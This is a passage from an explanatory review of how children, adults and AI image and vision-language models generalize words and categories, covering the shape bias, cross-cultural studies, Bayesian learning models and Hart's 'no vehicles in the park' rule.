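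The comparison is also unequal because the researchers searched for images that would expose the classifiers' weaknesses, but not for images that would expose a particular person's. A fairer test excludes the classifiers used to make each image. The original four matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed to make other classifiers disagree. Seventeen additional classifiers averaged 67.3% on the full set, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that were better at resisting tiny changes to an image were no closer to people's judgments.

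The 17 classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, although all were built to sort pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The 60 people, who had presumably seen different lions and trucks over their lives, agreed more often. This suggests that people share inductive biases about what such things look like, and that these biases contribute more to agreement than learning from the same examples does. The forced choice between two labels can't explain the gap, since Reznik and colleagues scored the classifiers on the same two labels.

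### Invented names for altered objects

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested how far people would extend a name they had just learned, whereas people in the image experiment chose between existing words. The researchers generated pictures of 90 objects and gave each object an invented name. Thirty were familiar things, such as a chair called a "blomwich", 30 were combinations, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing that exists. The researchers then altered each picture step by step. In some series they added or removed parts, and in others they deformed the object's shape or changed its texture, color, background or artistic style.

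Thirty native English speakers saw an original object beside an altered version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same name. Adding and removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by deforming the shape. Ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape brought the average below 3, so people leaned toward rejecting the name. Changes of color and texture mattered much less, in line with the shape bias that psychologists have also found in young children. By the last step, ratings averaged two points lower for the wholly new objects than for the familiar ones.

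The steps count how many times the researchers applied a change, not how large it was. Ten rounds of removing parts may alter a picture more than ten rounds of tinting it, so the ranking doesn't prove that people care more about parts than about color. The researchers also checked 100 of the edits to parts, shape and other high-level features and found that 18 had gone wrong, for example by removing one part and adding another.

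Tür and colleagues gave the same task to five vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and three were small. Their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.74 and 0.92, but the models extended the new names much more readily than people did. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's ratings were below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. The models also made little distinction between familiar and new objects.

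Some of this may be a general tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it still answered 6 out of 7 in about 30% of cases. A model can therefore rank the changes much as people do but still apply a name to many things that people would not. A correlation would not reveal this, because it ignores differences in overall level.

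The experiment is much less informative about whether people agreed with one another. There were 800 pairs of pictures and 2,400 ratings, so each pair got only three. If people in general are evenly divided over whether an altered object keeps its name, three people picked at random will still all give the same verdict one time in four. If the division is 90 to 10, they will do so 73% of the time. Three matching verdicts are therefore weak evidence of a consensus, and a single dissenting verdict could reflect the view of half the population or a mistaken key press.

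Tür and colleagues report a reliability of 0.80, where 1 is perfect, for the average of three people's ratings. This implies a reliability of about 0.57 for one person's ratings. The average rating is a reasonable guide to which changes matter most. But nobody rated the same pair twice, so, as with the 60–40 split, we can't tell whether people held stable but different views or were each unsure of their own answer.

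### When people converge and when they split

People who classify things by different features agree until a new case separates those features, as a penguin bred to fly but not swim would. On the numbers task, it made no difference inside the training range whether someone had found the V or memorized the examples. Most new things people come across probably don't separate these features either. A new model of chair, for example, looks like other chairs, has the same use and comes from the same sort of factory.

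Words such as "blasimart" divided people because they were the first whose ending and overall look pointed to different categories. But an item can be very strange even when the features people use all point to the same category. In the classifiers' images, whatever features the classifiers rely on pointed to different categories, but people mostly thought one label fit better.

People may not agree about every strange image. Reznik and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's vision may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is hard to design images to fool a particular individual. Such differences are much easier to find when the experimenter knows what people might be relying on. Little and McDaniel could divide their participants by changing one letter because they had designed their made-up training words to be learned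 in either of two ways.

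## Children extending a new noun by shape

The adults who learned "blasimark" had a long list of training words, but a young child often hears a new noun used for just one object and has to work out from that what else the noun applies to.

### One object, many possible meanings

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist would naturally write down "rabbit", but the word might mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. Quine thought that even complete evidence about how people use their words would leave the choice of translation open.

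Psychologists who study children mostly work on a milder version of this problem. A child who hears "spoon" for the first time might take it to mean the whole object, its color, the bowl at the end or that particular spoon. All these meanings fit the example, just as plus and quus both fit the sums in Kripke's case, but they have different extensions. A child who thinks "spoon" is a color will apply it to things that aren't spoons, so an experimenter can find out which meaning the child has adopted by offering other objects.

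In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested how children extend a new noun, in an experiment that became the model for the novel noun task. According to Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, the researcher showed the child a blue, U-shaped wooden object, about two inches square, and said it was a "dax". The researcher then brought out seven more objects. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but not in shape. The child had to say which were also daxes.

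The two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults in the experiment mostly applied the name to objects of the same shape, whatever the size or texture. When children heard no name and had to say which objects matched or went with the first one, they did not consistently choose by shape. Landau, Smith and Jones called the tendency to extend a new noun by shape the "shape bias". Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, reviewed the research in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the original samples were too small by today's standards, but think that 30 years of later work has shown the effect to be robust.

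### How many children choose by shape

In a similar experiment, reported in *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, Diesendruck and Bloom (2003) showed 16 Israeli three-year-olds an object called a "Patoo", then three others. One matched the Patoo only in shape, one only in color and one only in material. Each child chose one of the three, then did the same with three more sets of objects and names. On average, children chose the shape match 3.1 times out of 4, or 78% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Twelve of the 16 children chose it at least three times.

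If the choices divided in the same way for every set, two of these children would pick the same object only about 63% to 65% of the time. The four exceptions need not have been a different type of child. If every child had the same 78% chance of choosing by shape each time, we would expect three or four of the 16 to do so fewer than three times. The scores varied somewhat more than equal chances would produce, so some children probably leaned more toward shape than others. The children saw each set only once, so we can't tell how consistently each child would choose from the same set.

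### The average over 71 papers

Samah Abdelrahim and Michael Frank combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. They screened 170 papers and kept 71. Each was a published report of experiments in which young children extended a word and shape competed with some other property. The 71 papers provided 486 effect sizes.

The children in Diesendruck and Bloom's study made 3.1 shape choices on average, compared with the 1.33 expected from guessing. The standard deviation, which measures how much the children's scores varied, was 1.1. Dividing the difference from chance by the standard deviation gives an effect size of (3.1 − 1.33)/1.1, or about 1.6.

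Abdelrahim and Frank's average was much smaller, at 0.55, with an uncertainty interval of 0.36 to 0.74. It rose to 0.60 when they left out 51 effects for non-solid things. An average of 0.55 is clearly above chance, but if children's scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of children would still choose shape less often than chance. In a task with two options and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, children would on average choose shape about 66% of the time and the other object about a third of the time.

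The studies' results also differed greatly. Heterogeneity is the share of this variation that comes from real differences between studies rather than from which children happened to take part. It was 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, so testing more children in each study would have removed very little of the variation. The interval of 0.36 to 0.74 is for the average effect, and a single study's effect can fall well outside it. In one of Abdelrahim and Frank's models, effects for English, German and Spanish averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation between papers of about 0.72. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one in five papers would find that children chose shape less often than chance, however many children they tested.

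Age did not explain the variation. The groups' average ages ranged from 14 to 80 months, and none of the curves Abdelrahim and Frank tried fitted the results clearly better than a flat line. Each child's bias may still change with age, because researchers may adapt their tasks to the children's age, which could hide this. Since 405 of the 486 effects came from English, the average mostly describes children learning English.

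The average may also be too high because of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Imprecise estimates from small studies should be too high about as often as they are too low. In this literature, the less precise studies tended to report larger effects, as they would if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Abdelrahim and Frank treat this as suggestive, since small studies may also have used different methods. They left out unpublished theses and dissertations, which might have contained some of the missing results.

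### What happens when children can refuse

Cimpian and Markman (2005), in *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning*, argued that children in several earlier experiments chose by shape because they had to choose something. They showed photographs of familiar objects to children aged about three to five, and named the first object in each set in a puppet's "frog language". When the first object was a hat, the children could extend its new name to a chocolate of similar shape or to a piece of clothing of a different shape. The clothing was another hat in some experiments and a shirt in others. Sometimes the children could also put a sticker on a blank sheet to show that neither object had the name.

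The table gives the average results of four experiments, each with 24 children.

| Alternative to the shape match | Could children refuse? | Chose shape | Chose category | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same everyday category (another hat) | No | 28% | 72% | – |
| Same everyday category (another hat) | Yes | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Same broad category (a shirt) | No | 74% | 26% | – |
| Same broad category (a shirt) | Yes | 27% | 15% | 59% |

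Cimpian and Markman concluded that children expect a noun to name a kind of thing. On their account, young children often don't notice that a hat and a shirt are both clothing, so neither option seems right to them, and they choose by shape if they must answer. Cimpian and Markman cite an unpublished experiment by Michelle Chouinard in which 43% of children were unwilling to choose any of the objects, and many searched the room for a better one.

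The blank sheet had less effect on which object children preferred. Excluding refusals, children chose by shape 28% of the time in both of the first two rows, and 74% and 65% of the time in the last two. Like the adults' forced choice between "lion" and "race car", a child's forced choice shows only which option the child prefers.

Cimpian and Markman's objects were also familiar. Children who know what hats and chocolates are have a reason not to give them the same name, but they know nothing comparable about a dax. Kucker and colleagues reply that children rely on shape more for new categories than for well-known ones, and that they use it to make a first guess about what a new noun covers. If so, Cimpian and Markman's results show that children can override the shape bias when they know more about the objects, not that the bias doesn't exist.

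The form of the question also affects how children extend nouns to unfamiliar objects. Kucker and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Samuelson and others with soft objects that could change shape. Children who had to choose between a shape match and a material match picked the shape match. When the experimenter held up one object at a time and asked whether it had the name, children accepted both kinds of match, so the same noun had a wider extension.

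In a 2007 study by Samuelson and Jessica Horst, some children warmed up by matching a rubber duck to another duck, while others matched modeling dough to more dough. The second group was more likely to extend new nouns by material. In another study, 16-month-olds extended nouns by material more often when they sat in a high chair, where they usually encounter soft food, than when they sat at a table.

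Cimpian and Markman suspect that children settle on a strategy in the first few trials and then keep to it. In their first experiment, six of 12 children chose shape on all four trials with simple, isolated objects, about twice as many as we would expect if every child had a 71% chance of choosing shape on each trial. Some of these children may have had a lasting preference for shape, but others may only have been repeating their early choices.

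### Substances and animals

Children rely less on shape when a new noun names a non-solid substance. In *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, an MIT thesis, two-year-olds who heard a new word for such a substance applied it to more of the same substance, ignoring differences in shape, size and number. It made no difference whether the experimenter used grammar suited to objects ("a dax") or to substances ("some dax"). Kucker and colleagues cite a later experiment in which "a dax" led children to choose by shape even when the thing was not solid. Abdelrahim and Frank found no reliable difference between the effects of the two kinds of grammar across studies.

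Children also treat animals differently from artifacts, at least by age three. According to Kucker and colleagues, English-speaking two-year-olds go by shape even when an object has eyes or shoes. Three-year-olds extend the name of such an object only to things that match it in several ways, including texture. Graham and Poulin-Dubois, in *Infants' reliance on shape to generalize novel labels*, found that infants, like the two-year-olds, went by shape for both animate and inanimate objects.

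Children can extend the same object's name differently depending on how the object is described. Booth and Waxman told children short stories that presented the same objects either as living things or as artifacts. Children who heard that the objects were alive extended the names by shape and texture together. Those who heard that they were artifacts extended the names as they would for artifacts, even though the objects had eyes.

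### Shape for its own sake, or as a sign of kind

Psychologists disagree about why children use shape. On the attentional learning account, developed by Smith and her colleagues, children hear many nouns, such as "ball" and "chair", whose examples share a shape. They come to associate nouns with shape, so hearing a new noun automatically draws their attention to the object's shape. On the rival account, children think that nouns name kinds of object and treat shape as good evidence of an object's kind. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) had already set out the wider question of how the type of word, the type of thing it names and the features people generalize by are related. Their paper, *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, was a reply to Landau, Smith and Jones.

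Diesendruck and Bloom tested the two accounts by varying the question. Some children heard a name for the first object and had to find another with that name. Others heard no name and had to find an object "of the same kind" or one that "goes with" the first. If the bias depends on nouns, only the first group should choose by shape. The table shows the average number of shape choices out of four, where guessing would average 1.33.

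| Question | Two-year-olds | Three-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Which is also a Patoo? | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Which is of the same kind? | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Which goes with this? | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Children chose by shape just as often when asked about kinds as when asked about a name. The low scores in the last row also explain why earlier experiments seemed to show that the shape bias was special to naming. In those experiments, children who were not given a name for the object had to choose what "goes with" or "matches" it, which need not be a question about kinds.

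In a second experiment, three-year-olds heard a fact about the first object and had to say which other object it was true of. On average, they chose the shape match 2.7 times out of four when the fact seemed relevant to what kind of thing the object was, such as where a factory had made it, and 2.0 times when the fact was incidental, such as that the experimenter's uncle had given it as a present. Even 2.0 is above chance, which Diesendruck and Bloom had not expected. They suggest that the children thought there was a right answer and fell back on shape to find it.

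These results count against the claim that only nouns direct two- and three-year-olds to shape. As Diesendruck and Bloom acknowledge, they don't show where the bias toward shape comes from. The two-year-olds in their study averaged two years and eight months, so the bias could have begun with nouns and spread to other questions by then.

The two accounts differ in their predictions mainly when a child knows something about a new object besides its shape. If shape is only a sign of an object's kind, children should set it aside when they have better evidence about the kind. If nouns automatically direct children's attention to shape, that evidence should have little effect.

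### When shape and function point different ways

An object can look like one thing and work like another, so researchers can test whether children extend a name by shape or by function. Diesendruck and Bloom review the conflicting results. Dedre Gentner found in 1978 that children from two to five extended names by shape, those from five to 15 by function, and adults by shape again. Landau, Smith and Jones found in 1998 that children used shape even when they knew what the objects did. But in Deborah Kemler Nelson's experiments, children extended names by function even when another object looked more similar.

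Bloom's explanation is that the functions were of different kinds. One function in the 1998 study was wiping up water, which many things made of the right material can do. One of Kemler Nelson's objects could paint four parallel lines, which an object is unlikely to do unless somebody designed it to. On this view, children go by function when they can infer from it what the maker intended. Children can also go by an object's causal powers instead of its shape. In a 2000 experiment by Alison Gopnik and David Sobel, some blocks made a machine light up and play music. After hearing one of these called a "blicket", children were at least as likely to give the name to another block that worked the machine as to one that looked similar.

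Bloom's explanation fits the studies he compares, but he proposed it after their results were known, and it doesn't say how specific a function must be to outweigh shape. A child who sees an object that is shaped like the first dax but can't do what that dax did may still have no settled answer about whether it is a dax. *It's taking shape* reports that three-year-olds' shape bias also weakened when objects shared two features other than shape.

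The shape bias gives the clearest prediction for a solid, unfamiliar artifact whose use the child doesn't know. Most children will extend its name to another object of the same shape, even if the color, material and size differ. The bias doesn't predict which object they will choose when both have the right shape, as a monkey and a toy monkey do, or how far a shape can change before the name no longer applies. The children in Diesendruck and Bloom's study had one obvious shape match to choose, unlike the adults who judged gradually altered objects.

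## Where children's biases come from and how far they are shared

If all children are born with the same bias toward shape, they should extend new nouns in much the same way wherever they grow up. If they learn it from the words they hear and the things they handle, children with different experiences may extend the same noun differently. Psychologists have investigated this by trying to teach biases to one-year-olds and by comparing children with different vocabularies, languages and surroundings.

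### Teaching one-year-olds to go by shape

At 17 months, most children don't yet consistently extend new nouns by shape. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tried to teach them to. Eight children came to a weekly play session for seven weeks and learned four invented names. Each name belonged to two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colors and textures. The experimenter named each object at least ten times per session and briefly brought out an object of a different shape, saying that it did not have the name. Eight other children got no training.

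In the ninth week, all 16 children heard new names for objects they had never seen, and chose which of three other objects had the same name. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 70% of the time, and the untrained children 34%. Guessing would give 33%. According to their parents, the trained children also learned about 41 new names for objects over eight weeks of the study, and the untrained children about 14. The two groups learned other kinds of words at the same rate.

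A second experiment, with 24 children in three groups of eight, tested which part of the training mattered. One group got the original training. Another played with the same pairs of objects but heard no names for them. The third heard names, but two of the names went with a color and two with a texture.

| Training | Chose by the trained property, for trained objects | Chose by shape, for new names and objects |
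|---|---|---|
| Names that go with a shape | 66% | 65% |
| Same objects, no names | 62% | 32% |
| Names that go with a color or texture | 67% | 34% |

All three groups learned how the training objects belonged together, but only the first group came to expect other names to follow shape. If all the children in that group had the same chances of choosing each object, two of them would pick the same one 48% to 55% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the other groups. Children in the first group agreed more because they had learned from the same examples.

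Groups of eight are small, but the first experiment and its repetition gave similar results. Larissa Samuelson, who worked on both, ran a related study, *Statistical regularities in vocabulary guide language acquisition in connectionist models and 15-20-month-olds* (2002). Samuelson taught some of the children 12 real noun categories typical of the ones children learn early. These children developed a shape bias sooner than usual, while children who learned an untypical set of nouns, or no new nouns, did not. The children taught the typical nouns even extended names for non-solid substances by shape, unlike the two-year-olds in the MIT thesis. A simple neural network trained on the statistics of children's early nouns made the same mistake.

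In *Learn locally, think globally*, Perry, Samuelson and colleagues taught 12 categories to sixteen 18-month-olds, using very similar examples of each category for half of the children and more varied ones for the rest. They concluded that more varied examples help children generalize beyond the categories they have learned.

Children can also learn a different bias. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, spent seven weeks teaching twelve 17-month-olds names for objects while drawing attention to what the objects did. These infants began to extend new names by function, which two-year-olds don't usually do. Twelve others saw the same objects without hearing names or seeing the functions, and they didn't begin to extend names this way. The experiment shows that 17-month-olds can extend names by function, so their usual preference for shape probably isn't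 due to an inability to use function. It doesn't show whether infants need both the names and the demonstrations, because the control group had neither.

Training studies show that experience can produce a bias, but children outside the laboratory might acquire theirs in some other way. Smith and colleagues taught categories that were based perfectly on shape, but ordinary nouns don't follow shape so consistently.

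### Whether the bias grows with vocabulary

If children learn the bias from nouns, those who know more nouns should rely more on shape. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study that followed children over time and found that their attention to shape increased with the number of nouns they knew. Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Linda Smith reported in 2004 that the bias appears once children can say more than about 50 nouns. The children in the first training experiment started with fewer than 20 object names on average.

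Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Vocabulary and automatic attention*, tested 66 British children aged 17 to 31 months and analyzed the choices of 55. Children who could say more nouns chose the object of the same shape more often, but the correlation was only 0.32, so vocabulary accounted for about a tenth of the variation between children. The researchers also filmed where the children looked. Before hearing a name, children looked equally at the object of the same shape and the object of the same material. After hearing it, those who could say many nouns soon looked at the object they were going to choose, while those who could say fewer looked back and forth more. Choosing by shape may therefore start as a comparison and become more automatic with practice.

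Perry and Samuelson (2011), in *The Shape of the Vocabulary Predicts the Shape of the Bias*, found that differences in the kinds of nouns individual children knew predicted differences in how they extended new nouns. Two children in the same town could therefore have somewhat different biases if one knew more names for things like cups and the other knew more names for things like sand.

Other studies found no link between vocabulary and shape bias. Graham and Poulin-Dubois tested 73 infants in two experiments. In the second, infants with small vocabularies relied on shape as much as those with large ones. *Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children* likewise reports no reliable correlation in typically developing children, although autistic children showed one of 0.45 at one visit. The typically developing children probably showed no correlation because their shape bias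 varied too little from child to child.

That explanation may not cover the infants, although Graham and Poulin-Dubois tested shape only against color, and infants may need very few nouns to learn that color rarely matters. Bakopoulou and colleagues tested shape against material, which is a better guide than color to what some things are called. The correlations are also hard to interpret, because children who know more nouns are usually older and a bias toward shape may help children learn nouns. The training experiments are better evidence that nouns can cause the bias, since the researchers decided at random which children heard which names.

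### English, Japanese, Mandarin and Spanish

English grammar separates count nouns, such as "cow", from mass nouns, such as "mud". People say "a cow" but not "a mud", so a child who hears "a dax" has a clue that the word names an object. Japanese, Mandarin and Yucatec Mayan don't mark this difference in the same way, and researchers have found a weaker shape bias among their speakers.

In a 1997 study by Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner, both English- and Japanese-speaking children extended names by shape when the objects were complex artifacts with a clear function. For simple, uniform objects with no obvious function, the Japanese-speaking children relied less on shape than the English-speaking children did. One such object was a lump of wax molded into a kidney shape, which could be seen as either a thing or a piece of stuff.

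Kaveri Subrahmanyam and Hsin-Hua Chen found in 2006 that English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking three-year-olds both relied on shape. By age four, the Mandarin speakers relied on material while the English speakers still relied on shape, presumably because each group had learned more of its own language. Adults differed in the same way.

It seems more likely that listeners work out what sort of thing a phrase names from how people usually use such phrases in that language than that the language changes how they think about objects. *The origins of the shape bias* (Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence against the second explanation. English and Mandarin speakers distinguish objects from substances in the same way when a task involves no words. People who speak both languages show a shape bias when the task is in English but not when it is in Mandarin. If listeners do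 rely on usage, a bilingual person might extend "dax" differently depending on the language of the question, without being unsure about the object.

Spanish is a problem for this account, because it marks count and mass nouns much as English does, yet children who speak only Spanish show a weaker shape bias that develops more slowly. Early vocabulary doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Russell, Schonberg and Barreiro asked 19 adults to rate the similarity of the things that children's early words name, and in both languages the largest group was names for things of similar shape. Most of the results in Abdelrahim and Frank's meta-analysis came from English, so it can't settle the question.

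### The Tsimane'

Most children in these studies grow up surrounded by manufactured things. Cups vary in color and material but have similar shapes, so shape is a good guide to what counts as a cup. It is a poorer guide for plants, roots and stones. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues therefore compared people in the United States with the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon who farm and have less contact with industrial goods.

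Each person did a novel noun task once, choosing between a shape match, a material match and a color match. The children were mostly between three and nine years old. The last column gives the chance that two people from the same group would choose the same kind of match.

| Group | People | Shape | Material | Color | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children | 30 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 48% |
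| Tsimane' children | 37 | 32% | 43% | 24% | 35% |
| US adults | 144 | 69% | 28% | 3% | 55% |
| Tsimane' adults | 39 | 46% | 21% | 33% | 37% |

Two Tsimane' children would agree 35% of the time, hardly more than if both had guessed, and a Tsimane' child and a US child would agree about as often. So, at least for these objects, the Tsimane' children didn't simply share a bias different from the US children's. The percentages combine answers about three first objects, so children who saw the same one may have agreed somewhat more.

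The Tsimane' children understood the task. In two further experiments, with 42 and 30 children, one of the three choices had nothing in common with the first object. Only 7% and 10% of the children, respectively, chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Most children therefore agreed that the name did not cover that object, though they disagreed about which shared property the name went with. The researchers' Tsimane' interpreters also found the instructions straightforward, and did not think that shape was necessarily the right answer.

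Nobody answered twice, so some choices may not have been stable. The comparison has other weaknesses. The US adults saw photographs online, where material may be less noticeable, while everyone else saw real objects. The Tsimane' sentence introduced the name with a word for "one", which should suggest a whole object, but many Tsimane' speakers also accept that word with names for substances.

The researchers also did not measure what might have caused the difference. It could be the things people live among, the words their language has for those things, or which things adults talk about with children. *Cross‐Cultural Variation in the Noun Bias in Early Vocabulary Development*, which reviews the related question of why children learn so many nouns early, has the same problem. Its data come disproportionately from richer Western societies, where adults may be especially likely to teach children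 by talking about objects.

The Tsimane' also use canoes, machetes, shotguns and cooking utensils, and as far as the researchers know, their categories for these are similar to English ones. People who would guess differently about a word's meaning after seeing one object can evidently still end up applying everyday words to similar things.

### How a learner can acquire a bias

In 2007 Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum published a model of how a learner could acquire a bias such as the shape bias. The model uses Bayesian inference, in which a learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called its prior, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Perfors (2014) explains that in such models the prior generally stands for the biases a learner brings to the task.

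The model learns about particular categories and about categories in general at the same time. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a generalization about categories in general an overhypothesis, and explained it with bags of marbles. Someone who opens several bags and finds that each contains marbles of a single color will expect the same of the next bag. One blue marble from that bag then suggests that the rest are blue, even though the person has never seen a bag of blue marbles.

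A simplified calculation based on the training experiments shows that nouns can work like bags. Suppose a child considers two overhypotheses: that objects with the same name always have the same shape, or that names have nothing to do with shape and there are ten equally common shapes. The child starts out thinking the second is 100 times more likely, then learns four names, each for two objects of the same shape. These four matches are certain under the first overhypothesis, but under the second each has a 1 in 10 chance, so the chance of all four is 1 in 10,000. The odds therefore shift from 100 to 1 against the first overhypothesis to 100 to 1 in its favor. After seeing just one object with a fifth name, the child now expects other objects with that name to have the same shape.

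If the four names had gone with colors and textures, as they did for one group in the second experiment, the same child would have rejected the idea that names follow shape. A child who hears no names has no evidence about names, which fits the results for the group that only played with the objects.

Such a learner still needs something to begin with. The child in this example can already tell shapes apart and treats shape as a property that names might depend on. Smith and colleagues leave open whether children can do this before they learn names. They cite simulations in which a learner that did not at first represent properties such as shape separately came to do so by learning categories. So experience may explain why children prefer shape to color without explaining why they consider shape and color at all, rather than some property that would seem as odd to us as "quus".

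### Dalmatians and dogs

Learners with different biases may still agree once they have seen more examples. *Word learning as Bayesian inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains how, using the size principle. Suppose someone points to a dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean "dalmatian" or "dog". If it means "dog", it would be an odd coincidence for the next two feps to be dalmatians too, since most dogs are not.

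The principle assumes that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. A meaning that covers a given number of objects then gives *n* examples the probability

P(examples | meaning) = (1/size)ⁿ

if it covers all of them, and zero if it does not. Let "dalmatian" cover 5 objects and "dog" 50. One dalmatian has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow meaning and 1/50 under the broad one, so it favors the narrow meaning by 10 to 1. Three dalmatians favor it by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1.

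Suppose one learner begins with no preference between the meanings. A second thinks that new words usually name ordinary categories such as dogs, and so favors "dog" by 20 to 1. For the second learner, the odds on the narrow meaning are 10 to 20 after one dalmatian and 1,000 to 20 after three. The table gives the probability that each learner assigns to the narrow meaning.

| Learner | After one dalmatian | After three dalmatians |
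|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Favors "dog" 20 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

After one example, the first learner would probably refuse to call a poodle a fep, and the second would probably agree. After three, both would almost certainly refuse. Their biases still differ, but the examples now outweigh those biases. A learner who had favored "dog" by 1,000 to 1 would be undecided after three dalmatians and would need a fourth to reach a probability of 0.91 for "dalmatian."

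This works only if both learners think the examples are a random sample of feps. If one learner thinks the speaker was at a dalmatian show and named whatever was there, that learner would expect three dalmatians whichever meaning "fep" has, so the examples don't change that learner's probabilities.

### Whether people narrow a word's meaning

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the principle with photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, repeated the task with 58 adults. The adults saw one or more examples of a "wug", such as a green pepper, and picked out all the other wugs from 24 pictures. The next table shows how often they included a different type of thing from the same ordinary category, such as another kind of pepper.

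| Experiment | After one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | 76% | 9% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three examples together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three examples one at a time | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, six examples one at a time | 40% | 52% |

In Xu and Tenenbaum's results, the additional examples also increased agreement between people. If the averages held for every picture, two adults would have treated such a picture the same way 64% of the time after one example and 84% after three. For two children, the figures would have been 52% and 89%.

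Spencer and colleagues got the same narrowing when the three examples were on the screen together, but not when they appeared one at a time. Even with six examples, which should have had a far stronger effect than three, people still extended the word broadly. Spencer and colleagues concluded that people narrow a word's meaning because seeing things side by side helps them notice small details they share. That would be a serious limit, because children usually meet a word's examples at different times and places.

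Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 versions of the task with 50 people each to find out why the two studies disagreed, and reproduced both results. The order of the questions mattered most. In the six versions where people saw the single examples first, they extended the word much more narrowly after three examples than after one, by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. In the six versions where the sets of three came first, the difference disappeared or was slightly reversed.

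Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three green peppers treat a single green pepper as the fourth in the series, and so extend its name narrowly too. People extended the name narrowly even when the single pepper had a new name, perhaps because they paid little attention to the names.

This explains the low figures after one example, but not all of Spencer and colleagues' results. When people saw three examples one at a time, those questions came first, so earlier questions couldn't have affected the 53%. Lewis and Frank also found that people who started with sets of three extended the words more broadly if the examples appeared one at a time. They suggest that the moving display made people less certain, but call this explanation highly speculative. Still, Lewis and Frank's study, with 600 participants, is the better evidence that people can narrow a word's meaning without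 seeing the examples side by side. It also shows that a person's answer about the same pepper can depend on which questions came before.

### What more examples cannot settle

Even a perfect Bayesian learner can't use examples to choose between meanings that predict them equally well. Suppose "dalmatian" could mean either a dog with dalmatian parents or a dog that looks a certain way. If both meanings cover the same five dogs, *n* examples have a probability of (1/5)ⁿ under each. These probabilities are equal for any *n*, so a learner who starts out favoring the ancestry meaning by 20 to 1 will still favor it by 20 to 1 after a thousand examples.

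Learners could decide between the two meanings only if they saw a dog that fits one and not the other, such as a puppy with dalmatian parents but no spots, and were told whether it is a dalmatian. An adult can usually tell a child the answer, but not in a case like the dire wolf pups, where adults disagree.

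## Experiments on applying a written rule to unforeseen cases

People can leave open what to call the dire wolf pups, but someone applying a written rule usually has to decide whether it covers a case. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Researchers have since asked thousands of people about this rule and others like it.

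### Hart's core and Fuller's truck

Hart thought that a general word such as "vehicle" must have some standard cases that nobody doubts, because otherwise people could not use it to make rules. He called these cases the word's core. He called the debatable cases, which share some features with the standard ones but lack others, its penumbra. By 1961 he was describing such words and rules as having "open texture", a term Waismann had introduced.

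*Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert 2020) compares the two versions of the idea. Waismann described strange things, such as the giant cat, and asked what to call them. Hart started with a word in a rule and asked which things it covers, using ordinary examples. Zeifert considers this a difference of degree, and points out that Waismann also used an ordinary example, the word "intelligent". But the difference affects what the author of a rule can do. An author in 1958 knew about bicycles and could have mentioned them, just as people can agree on a height for "tall". Bicycles are therefore a borderline case but not a novel one. Hart also had in mind the cases that nature and human invention keep producing, and no author could list all of those.

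The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with a different kind of example. Some residents want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others, who think it will be an eyesore, object that the rule forbids vehicles. Fuller thought the rule obviously allows the memorial, and that people can see this only by considering what the rule is for. If its purpose is to keep visitors safe, a truck on a pedestal doesn't matter. Fuller held that people always need a rule's purpose to apply it, even to an ordinary car, while Hart thought the words were enough in plain cases.

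Everyone agrees that Fuller's truck is a vehicle, so the concept clearly applies to it, but whether the rule covers it is still open. People may disagree about whether a bicycle is a vehicle as well as whether the rule covers it.

### Whether an airplane is a vehicle

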